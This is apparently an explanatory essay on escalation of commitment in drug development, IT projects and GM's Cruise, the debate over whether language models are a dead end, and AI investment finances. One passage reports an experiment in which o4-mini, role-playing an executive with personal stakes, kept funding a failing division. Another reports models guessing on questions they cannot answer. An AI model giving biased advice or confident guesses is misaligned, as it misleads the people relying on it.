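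Delay was unrelated to several independent measures of drug quality, to expected sales and to how much the firm had experimented with doses, which suggests that the delayed drugs were not simply better. Guenzel and Liu also isolated the delays caused by crowding at the hospitals and clinics running the trials, and found an effect of similar size. This test assumes that crowding affects the decision only by causing delay, which is plausible but hard to prove.

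Delay predicted continuation twice as strongly when the same chief executive was in charge at the beginning and end of the phase, much as Guenzel found with takeovers. Continuing delayed projects also crowded out new ones, especially for other diseases. The harm to patients is less clear. Drugs that reached the market because of such persistence did not cause significantly more side effects, and some treated diseases that had few other treatments.

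### Give the decision to someone with another project

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, compared mature and early-stage companies developing cancer drugs. The mature companies had drugs on the market and many more in development, while the early-stage companies had no successful drug yet and typically only one or two candidates. The sample covered 235 drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002.

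American regulators require three phases of trials in people. Phase I mostly tests safety, on a few dozen patients. Phase II also tests whether the drug works. Phase III can involve thousands of patients. Guedj and Scharfstein cite estimates that Phase I cost an average of $15 million, Phase II $24 million and Phase III $86 million.

| | Mature firms | Early-stage firms | Early-stage firms with large cash reserves |
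|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs that moved from Phase I to Phase II | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
| Phase II patients whose tumours shrank | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs that moved from Phase II to Phase III | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

The early-stage firms moved more drugs into Phase II and got worse results there. Guedj and Scharfstein explain this by adding a private benefit, *b*, to the forward-looking rule. Managers gain *b* from keeping the project alive, for example by keeping a job that uses their particular expertise, so they continue when *pV* − *C* + *b* exceeds *A*. In the staged example, the sponsor would lose 4.9 by continuing after two failures, but a manager whose private benefit is larger than that will still want to continue. Managers of mature firms also get such benefits, but they get them from whichever drug they choose, so they have less reason to protect a bad one.

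Past spending plays no part in this account. The managers are protecting their future, which makes it escalation without a sunk-cost mistake.

Among inexperienced firms, those with plenty of cash did worse than those without it. Other researchers had suggested that larger firms run trials better because they have more practice, but that doesn't easily explain this difference. A shortage of money seems to have worked as a crude kill criterion, because a firm with little cash had to persuade new investors before it could start the next phase. This comparison is observational, though, so cash-rich firms may have differed in other ways, such as working on more fashionable ideas.

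If this account is right, a sponsor could make stopping easier by funding rival teams, so that its managers always have another project to move to. Rival teams would also let outsiders compare projects at similar budgets, which they usually can't do. But rival teams cost more. In the staged example, a sponsor who starts two paths at once pays for the second path's first stage even though the first path has a 55% chance of passing its test. When there is no hurry, trying one path after another is cheaper.

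### What it takes to stop a failing computer system

Information technology has some of the best-documented cases of late stopping. Mark Keil and Ramiro Montealegre's *Cutting Your Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, draws on more than 40 of them and cites a survey in which auditors of computer systems judged that 30 to 40% of projects showed some escalation. California's child-support system is a typical example of the worst cases. The state signed a $75.5 million contract in 1992 and cancelled the project in November 1997, ten months after an independent firm concluded that its problems would probably never be solved. By then the cost may have reached $345 million.

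Separating the people who start a project from the people who review it, as is usually advised, is not enough. When Peter Rawlins became chief executive of the London Stock Exchange in November 1989, for example, he inherited Taurus, a project to build a computer system for settling share trades. He doubted it from the beginning, but colleagues told him it was in good hands and asked him not to touch it, and he left it alone for three years.

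The exchange also got an outside review of Taurus in August 1991 from Coopers & Lybrand, a firm that already had a partner overseeing the work. The review concluded that the project was still feasible but would finish a year late. In autumn 1992 Rawlins refused a request for more consultants and hired a different firm, Andersen Consulting, which reported that the system was "not designed, let alone built" and needed about three more years.

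Rawlins then had to get the board to agree. He expected it to dismiss a report from Andersen, a rival of Coopers & Lybrand, so he asked Coopers to look again, and this time it largely agreed with Andersen. He checked that the old system could keep running and began planning a simpler replacement. He also offered to take the blame. The exchange cancelled Taurus in March 1993 and Rawlins resigned the same day. The exchange had spent more than £80 million, and firms in the City of London had spent an estimated £400 million preparing for the system.

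Much of this story comes from Rawlins, who had reasons to present his slow start as realism. But the final months show that a chief executive needed much more than good evidence before the board would stop.

Saving face also mattered in Denver, where the city's new airport could not open because its automated baggage system didn't work. Each day of delay cost about $1 million. The mayor, Wellington Webb, eventually had workers move the bags with tugs and carts. City officials called this a backup, never admitted that it was the replacement, and blamed the contractor for the failure. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late. Keil and Montealegre recommend managing impressions in this way, but an organisation that disguises a mistake has less chance to learn from it.

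Exit clauses deal with a different obstacle, the contracts that make leaving expensive. After THORP, Walker advised planning the exit from a project at the same time as the entry. In the staged example, the right to stop adds only 1.3 at the start to a project worth 40, because the sponsor would use it about a quarter of the time and save 4.9 each time. An exit clause that cost an extra 5 would therefore not be worth buying.

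The answer changes if the last stage costs 60 instead of 20, which is closer to how drug trials work. A sponsor bound to all three stages would then pay 100 for an expected return of 100, an expected gain of zero. A sponsor who could leave after any test would stop after a first failure and expect to gain 16. Exit clauses are therefore most valuable when the largest bills come last. A supplier who has to build a factory for one customer will resist them for the same reason.

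### General Motors and Cruise

General Motors, for example, recently stopped funding Cruise, its majority-owned driverless taxi business. It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). In 2021 it forecast that Cruise would bring in $50 billion a year by 2030 (Muller, *GM's Mary Barra is "not going anywhere"*, 2026). In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and California suspended Cruise's permit to operate without drivers.

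On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money still needed to expand the business (GM, 2024). Both reasons concern the future, and the announcement doesn't mention the $10 billion. Mary Barra, the chief executive, told analysts that deploying, maintaining and growing a fleet would take "quite a bit of capital" (RetailWire, *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans*, 2024). GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year. It merged Cruise's engineers with its own to work on driver assistance and, eventually, on self-driving cars for private owners.

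Companies tend to give forward-looking reasons in public whatever their motives, so the announcement is weak evidence about how GM reached its decision. The action is stronger evidence because Barra had run the company since 2014 and championed Cruise, which makes her an exception to the pattern Guenzel found.

What happened to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, may be a poor guide to whether the decision was right. Its service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone, though its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

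Waymo's growth shows that the technology works, but GM had not denied that. GM's question was whether Cruise could catch up at a price worth paying. Waymo's strength makes the market more competitive, which supports GM's reasoning, and the empty miles suggest that a busy service can still be expensive to run. Nobody knows what Cruise would have achieved with another few billion dollars.

GM also kept part of its option on robotaxis. Its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said in 2026 that its work on personal self-driving cars would eventually overlap with robotaxis (Popa, 2026, *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*). Barra told Muller that none of her changes of strategy was a reversal, and called them adjustments of "10 degrees this way, 10 degrees that way". That may accurately describe a company that preserved some of what it had bought. It also resembles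 Denver's backup system, because giving the same goal a new name makes it easier to abandon the old project.

### Asking a language model

A sponsor who wants an adviser with no career at stake might turn to a language model. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) used versions of Staw's experiment to test whether such models escalate their commitment to a failing choice. The 6,500 trials used o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025 that newer models have since overtaken.

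In the first version, the model played a financial executive who gave $10 million to one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done, and then divided another $20 million between the two. After bad results, it gave the first division an average of $4.65 million, compared with $5.18 million when the prompt said a predecessor had made the first choice. The model therefore gave slightly less when it was responsible for the failure, whereas Staw found that people gave more. In another version, the model advised a vice-president who wanted to put more money into a division that was doing badly, and it did not support the plan in any of 500 trials.

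The results changed when the model played a vice-president with a great deal to lose. The character had championed a declining division for over twenty years, held stock options that depended on it, and was paying for a child's education while going through a divorce. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

Barkett and colleagues interpret this as escalation of commitment, but the prompt also gave the character a financial interest in the failing division. This is the private benefit *b* from the drug company example, and a model that plays the part faithfully will take it into account. The experiment had no matching trial without these pressures, so it can't separate loyalty to a past choice from the incentives in the story.

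The results from a further version, in which two copies of the model discussed the decision, are too unreliable to use. The paper reports that pairs of equals escalated in 99.2% of trials and pairs with a boss and an adviser in 46.2%, but its figures for how the pairs divided the money are inconsistent. For one division, the average share is 0.46 in one group and 0.99 in the other, yet 0.49 for both groups combined. Because the groups are almost equal in size, the combined average should be about 0.73.

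The experiments support a modest precaution for anyone who asks a model whether to continue a project. The prompt should contain the remaining cost, the evidence and the alternatives, and leave out who started the project and what they stand to lose.

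## Are large language models a dead end for AI research?

A large language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. From about 2020, AI companies improved these models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Several leading researchers think this approach will never reach human-level intelligence, and some think it is also crowding out research that could. The critics have made enough predictions that the first claim can be checked against what has happened. The second is harder to test because it concerns research that people did not do.

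### The sceptics' case

Richard Sutton makes the most fundamental objection. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which supporters of scaling often cite, argued that methods that use ever more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. But in a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models may be beaten in the same way, because they depend on text that people wrote. In his view, they learn what a person would say, but not what will happen if they act. Nothing in that training defines a right answer, so a model has no way to find out that it was wrong.

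In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton complained that a model's weights never change once people start using it. Companies hope to make up for the limited supply of human text with synthetic, or computer-generated, data. Sutton called this "a big mistake", because any simulation is far simpler than the world. Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab with him, gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. He said experts would have to work out what synthetic data to generate for the drone, whereas it could learn from its own flights without their help. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies had trained successfully in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulations by hand.

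Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that the industry was heading towards a "dead end", according to NYU (2026). He had left Meta to build world models, which learn to predict how the physical world will respond to an action (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In July he accepted that language models could write code and pass the bar exam, but called them "completely useless" for signals such as video from industrial sensors (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*).

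LeCun also argued in his 2024 lectures that long answers are bound to go wrong. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, repeats the argument. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has less than a 0.01% chance.

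LeCun's other argument compares the amount of data that models and children receive. *Yann LeCun: Training AI on Text Alone Can Never Reach Human-Level Intelligence* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report from November 2026, sets out his arithmetic. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which LeCun rounds to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which comes to 115 terabytes. The child has therefore received about as much data through sight alone as the model has from nearly all the public text on the internet. However, the comparison measures bytes rather than information. One moment of vision is almost identical to the next, and children who are born blind also learn to reason about objects and causes.

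Gary Marcus, who co-wrote Lenat's last paper, has long argued that neural networks are unreliable at tasks with exact rules, and that developers should combine them with the symbolic methods of older AI. The computer scientist Sara Hooker challenged the assumption that bigger models are always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024). Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* points out that Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, outperforms the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Llama-3 8B trained on about four times as much text, so scaling data instead of size explains part of the gain. But it used only about a fifth of the computing, so better methods must account for much of it.

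Many researchers shared these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. That November, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the winners of the 2012 ImageNet contest, said the age of scaling was ending. He expected that making models another hundred times larger would improve them but not transform them.

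### How the predictions turned out

Marcus made some of the most specific predictions. In *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) he argued that no amount of training data would give these models a true understanding of multiplication. He cited a model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples that still often got long multiplications wrong. In July 2024 he wrote that generative AI "will soon flame out" (*AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*). In another essay he repeated an estimate that mastering BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, by scaling up models would use more than a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. By 2025 the best models had almost mastered BIG-Bench's most difficult tasks, and Google researchers had to write harder replacements.

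Progress in mathematics has been faster still. When the research group Epoch AI opened Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

In July 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible nonsense. In August Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, but had found a new related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* correctly reported that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The same month,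 an essay on Schneier on Security, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's maintainers certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

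This success shows a weakness in LeCun's formula, which assumes that nobody corrects errors. A system that checks every step can discard a bad one and try again. If one step in a thousand is bad, retrying adds only about 0.1% to the work. The formula is still a fair warning about long tasks where errors go uncaught.

Marcus called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), but denied that AI had done it alone. He stressed that Alpöge guided the work for several months and that it used Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people wrote over many years. He is right that the guidance mattered, but Alpöge also said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

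Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory at chess, which was impressive but did not carry over to much else. This is his best argument, because few fields have anything like Lean to check the work. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and today's leading models are improving across many kinds of task. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, compared with 169 for the previous best model. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If large language models were reaching a dead end, these gains should be shrinking, and so far they have not.

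| Claim | Made | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More data will not give models a true grasp of multiplication (Marcus) | October 2023 | Models can run code to multiply, so the limit matters little in practice |
| Errors grow exponentially with the length of the answer (LeCun) | 2024 | Wrong where a checker can catch errors |
| Generative AI will soon flame out (Marcus) | July 2024 | Wrong about ability, which has kept rising |
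| Language models lack goals and ground truth, except in mathematics (Sutton) | September 2025 | The exception was correct, and the wider objection is partly out of date |
| AI cannot yet write a delicate 150-page proof (Buzzard) | July 2026 | Overtaken in November 2026 |
| World models will bring the next breakthrough (LeCun) | October 2026 | Undecided, with no date attached |

Sutton's record is the best of these. Before the research-level results of 2026, he told Patel that mathematics was different because a system can work out the consequences of its assumptions by computation and can have the goal of finding a proof. LeCun conceded something similar about mathematics and code in October 2026, when most of those results were already known (Phoenix New Media's *Next-Generation AI Must Understand the Real World* (2026)).

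### The same path or a new one?

The leading systems of 2026 are trained to do much more than predict text. After the initial training, developers use reinforcement learning. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, let it make many attempts, and adjust its weights to make the successful attempts more likely. This supplies the goal and the test of right and wrong that Sutton said were missing, but only during training and only for tasks where someone can write such a program.

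The model also produces intermediate working before it answers, and it can drop an approach that fails. Developers can therefore use more computing on a hard question without training a new model. The model can use tools such as a search engine, a programming language or Lean. In an agent, an ordinary program called a harness runs the model in a loop, passing each of the model's requests to a tool and returning the result until the task is finished.

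Marcus thinks these additions prove his point. Apple researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning models could solve small versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, but failed on larger ones. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so ten disks need 1,023. Marcus called this "a knockout blow for LLMs" in an essay published in Communications of the ACM, and he was still defending the Apple result in April 2026 (*Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*). A model that can write and run a short program avoids the difficulty. Marcus would say that the program, which is classical symbolic computing, then does what the network could not.

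He made the same argument about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after its source code leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* he described a central component of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, written as if–then rules in the style of early symbolic AI. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it combined neural networks with symbolic AI, not because of scaling.

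A harness was clearly necessary, but the timing suggests that the better model made the difference. Programmers had been using Claude Code since early 2025, but Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the breakthrough to November 2025, when Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.5, to run inside it. Anthropic has not disclosed how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better training. The if–then rules also contain very little knowledge about programming; that knowledge is in the network's weights. Mathlib is closer to the tradition Marcus defends, because people wrote its contents by hand, as Lenat's staff did for Cyc. But the Riemann proof was more than eight times as long as the library it drew on.

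These additions are a change of path only if they replaced the path's core, in Lakatos's sense. If the core was the claim that larger models and more text would be enough, companies have abandoned it, and the sceptics and most of the AAAI's respondents were right. If it was the claim that large neural networks will keep improving as they get more computing power and more to learn from, the additions are changes around the core. The second description fits better, because developers kept the trained models and built on them, whereas a dead end would have forced them to start again from something else.

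### Weaknesses that remain

Language models still often guess when they do not know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions that they may decline to answer. In November 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October the figure was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Since all of these are built around language models, the large differences suggest that guessing depends more on how developers train a model than on any limit of the approach. But guessing remains a serious problem for anyone who needs to trust a model's answers.

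Sutton's complaint about fixed weights is harder to answer. Assistants can store notes about a user and consult them later, but this doesn't change the network. A model that makes the same mistake for a thousand customers learns nothing from it until its developers train it again. LeCun is also right that the physical world has proved harder than mathematics. No car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can, although most teenagers learn to drive within hours. Waymo's robotaxis operate without a driver, but only in areas Waymo has chosen.

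### What small exponents mean for cost

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. The loss falls smoothly as the model gets more resources, according to the formula *L* = *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup>, where *A* is a constant, *N* is the amount of data, computing or weights, and α determines how quickly the loss falls. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) gives a typical range of 0.05 to 0.10 for α. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>1/α</sup> times the resources, which is 1,024 times when α is 0.10 and about a million times when it is 0.05.

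Suppose a training run costs $100 million, and neither prices nor methods improve.

| Exponent | Cost of a run with 10% less loss | Cost of a run with half the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $290 million | $102 billion |
| 0.05 | $820 million | $105 trillion |

The last figure is close to the world economy's annual output. Succi and colleagues call this regime unsustainable and want researchers to pay more attention to physical insight and world models.

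Halving the loss may be the wrong target, however, because nobody can predict with certainty what a person will write next, so some loss will always remain. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the formula *L* = 1.7 + 1070 *C*<sup>−0.155</sup>, where *C* is the number of calculations in training and 1.7 is the part of the loss that cannot be removed. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023, the loss is 1.84, of which 0.14 is avoidable. Ten times as much computing lowers the loss to 1.80, which cuts the total by only about 2% but the avoidable part by 30%. Halving the avoidable part would take nearly 90 times the computing, which is expensive but far less than a million times.

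Succi and colleagues reply that a floor makes matters worse, because large models are already close to it and so their total loss falls more slowly. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that total loss can't fall much further, not how useful the remaining reduction would be.

Computing also gets cheaper. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing and better algorithms make each calculation about three times as effective. Together, these gains multiply what a fixed budget can do by about 4.5 a year. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take under five years and a millionfold increase about nine. Neural networks have overcome cost limits of this kind before, though the algorithmic gains may not continue. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the current approach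 may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade.

The loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Dubach (2026), summarising Hooker in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, writes that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss in initial training. Gundlach and colleagues find that as the loss falls, scores on one exam-style benchmark rise slowly, then quickly, then level off, so a tiny reduction in loss can bring a large gain or almost none. They are unsure whether their formula applies to reinforcement learning, where models may learn skills that do not appear in human text.

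The returns to scale are nevertheless diminishing. Epoch's index has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, while the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, according to Genewein and colleagues. Each similar gain has therefore needed several times as much computing as the last. Progress would probably slow if companies could no longer afford such increases.

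### Have language models crowded out something better?

A research path can work well and still have displaced a better one. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2021), Hooker argued that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is the best idea. One of her examples is deep learning, which benefited from chips designed for video games. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did much the same with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. Neural networks had lacked suitable hardware, and other ideas may still lack it. Chip makers now design their products for the Transformer, which makes it harder for a rival that needs a different kind of calculation to compete.

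Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend this idea to what they call the "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead researchers to adopt goals that lack scientific, engineering or social merit. One of their examples is OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that was excellent at something else, such as modelling the climate, would look like a failure by that standard. Another example is top benchmark scores, which researchers pursue because they bring money and reputation.

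Goldfeder and colleagues put the complaint most strongly, writing that "homogeneity kills research". They argue, much as Mabrok does for science in general, that a field with one dominant design explores fewer alternatives and may miss a better one. They want researchers to aim for systems that learn new tasks quickly, and to judge them by how fast they learn. They rely partly on a theorem that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem does not rule out one very broad system, because the problems people care about are a tiny, related subset of all possible problems.

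Neither their paper nor Lu and colleagues' count of papers measures how much the concentration has slowed progress. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the argument, since he was raising $1 billion for his own approach, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. This suggests that rival approaches can get some funding, though $1 billion is about a six-hundredth of what Meta alone has committed to American infrastructure through 2028.

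The successes of language models cannot settle this question. If a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would raise estimates of what the current path can achieve, but it would not show how valuable the best alternative is. Similarly, in Arthur's model, buyers who choose only technology A learn nothing about technology B.

Even a fair comparison of the two paths can mislead if it is done at a small scale. Suppose a language model's error falls as its budget grows, with an exponent of 0.1. A rival makes twice as many errors at the same starting budget, but its error falls with an exponent of 0.2. The language model would do better in a small test, but the rival would overtake it once both budgets had grown about 1,000-fold.

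| Budget, as a multiple of the starting budget | Language model's error | Rival's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The rival system has a higher error than the language model until both have more than 1,000 times the starting budget. A funder who looked only at which system was ahead would drop the rival long before then. But over the first hundredfold increase in budget, the rival's error falls by 60% and the language model's by 37%. A funder who tested both systems at two budgets could therefore see early that the rival was improving faster, though not whether that would last.

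Performance on tasks where language models are weak would also help settle the question. A robot that learned household jobs from a few hours of its own experience, with no language model inside it, would be strong evidence for LeCun and Sutton's claim that the field took a wrong turn. Their claim will be much weaker if the first capable household robots have language models at their core. The search for alternatives may also depend on language models. Genewein and colleagues list a change of paradigm among the ways AI could advance beyond human level, and they expect AI to speed up AI research. If language models helped researchers find a better approach, they would not have been a dead end, even if nobody used them afterwards.

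## Could AI spending be a financial mistake even if the technology works?

AI was improving quickly, but by late 2026 so much money was at stake that some investors had begun to doubt it would earn a return.

### Spending, borrowing and revenue

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft are spending far more on data centres than anyone else. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Charles Fitzgerald (2026) tracks their planned capital expenditure for 2026.

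| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

He thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Wider definitions of spending give higher totals for 2026. In July the data company FactSet put that year's spending by the big cloud companies at about $800 billion, counting finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

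Until recently these companies could pay for construction out of their own profits. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that only Microsoft had positive free cash flow in the latest quarter. It also reports that Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of new shares and Meta is considering selling $95 billion.

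They are also borrowing. By late October 2026, cloud companies and data-centre developers had sold nearly $368 billion of bonds that year, more than six times as much as a year earlier, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. Estimates that cover more kinds of borrower are higher. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports the $599 billion estimate and a separate Federal Reserve measure of more than $680 billion. The Bank of England puts the big cloud companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including commitments not on their balance sheets.

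Revenue is also growing fast. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's sales rose 103% to $30.7 billion and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sales rose 39% to $46 billion, though both figures include ordinary computing services.

Anthropic's finances can be examined more closely because the company had to publish its accounts before selling shares in November. The table combines figures from *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

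| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $0.69 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $0.57 billion |

Headlines gave much larger losses, $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Most of those losses are an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that holders can convert into its shares, and when the company's value rises, accountants record the increase in the notes' value as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half.

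Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 19 November (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). That valued the company at roughly $1.7 trillion, about 25 times its current annual rate of revenue.

People who bought at that price could lose out even if Anthropic thrives. Suppose that in five years it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and its shares trade at 20 times annual profit. If revenue had grown fivefold, to $340 billion a year, the company would still be worth $1.7 trillion, and the buyers would have gained nothing. For them to earn 10% a year, revenue would have to grow about eightfold.

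### Building a data centre and running one

Building a data centre, keeping it running and building another are separate decisions. Suppose a data centre costs 100 to build and lasts five years. It earns 15 a year and costs 5 a year to run, so over five years it brings in 50 after running costs and the owner loses 50. The owner should still keep it open, because closing it would give up 10 a year and recover nothing. But building a second one on the same terms would lose another 50.

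Closing the data centre because it will never earn back the 100 it cost would be a sunk-cost mistake. The 10 a year it brings in is enough to justify running it, but a manager who concludes from this that the company should build more is also mistaken. A new data centre with the same cost and a five-year life would have to bring in 20 a year to justify building it.

Construction sites fall in between. An owner who has spent 60 when the true revenue becomes clear should finish, because spending another 40 will bring in 50. An owner who has spent only 40 should stop, because finishing would cost another 60 for the same 50. So after a fall in demand, companies may sensibly complete many data centres that they would not have started had they known, and to outsiders this will look like a refusal to admit failure.

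Contracts create the same problem for projects that have not begun. Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and Almazora reports that Anthropic cannot cancel many of its contracts or must pay regardless of how much it uses. Once a company is bound to pay, it should use the capacity whenever that earns more than the extra cost of running it, even if signing was a mistake.

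Anthropic had a financial reason to sign. Nolan reports that the company pays significantly more for computing on short contracts than on long ones, and that this expense was the main cause of its third-quarter operating loss. Anthropic is in effect giving up some of its right to stop in return for a lower price, which is a good deal only if demand holds up for most of the decade.

### How long do the chips last?

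Much of the argument over AI's finances depends on the lifetime of the equipment. The table keeps the example's figures and changes only that lifetime.

| Years of use | Income after running costs | Result of the whole project | Yearly profit in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | −70 | −23 |
| 5 | 50 | −50 | −10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 120 | +20 | +2 |

The last column comes from depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life. A company that expects its chips to last ten years charges 10 a year against its income and reports breaking even. If it expects five years, it charges 20 a year and reports a loss. The charge is not a cash payment, so a company can raise its reported profit by assuming a longer life, but this does not make the chips useful for longer. The table leaves out interest. An owner who borrowed the whole 100 at 6% would need nearly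 16 years to pay it back.

Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the same split applied to all four companies, about $475 billion of this year's spending would be on servers and networks. That comes to $79 billion a year if spread over six years, or $158 billion a year over three.

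Chips can also become unprofitable to run before they break. Suppose newer chips push down the price of computing, so the data centre's revenue falls by 30% a year, from 15 to 10.5, 7.4, 5.1 and then 3.6. In the fifth year, revenue no longer covers the annual running costs of 5, and the owner should switch the data centre off. By then it will have earned only 18 in total after running costs.

### Do customers pay enough?

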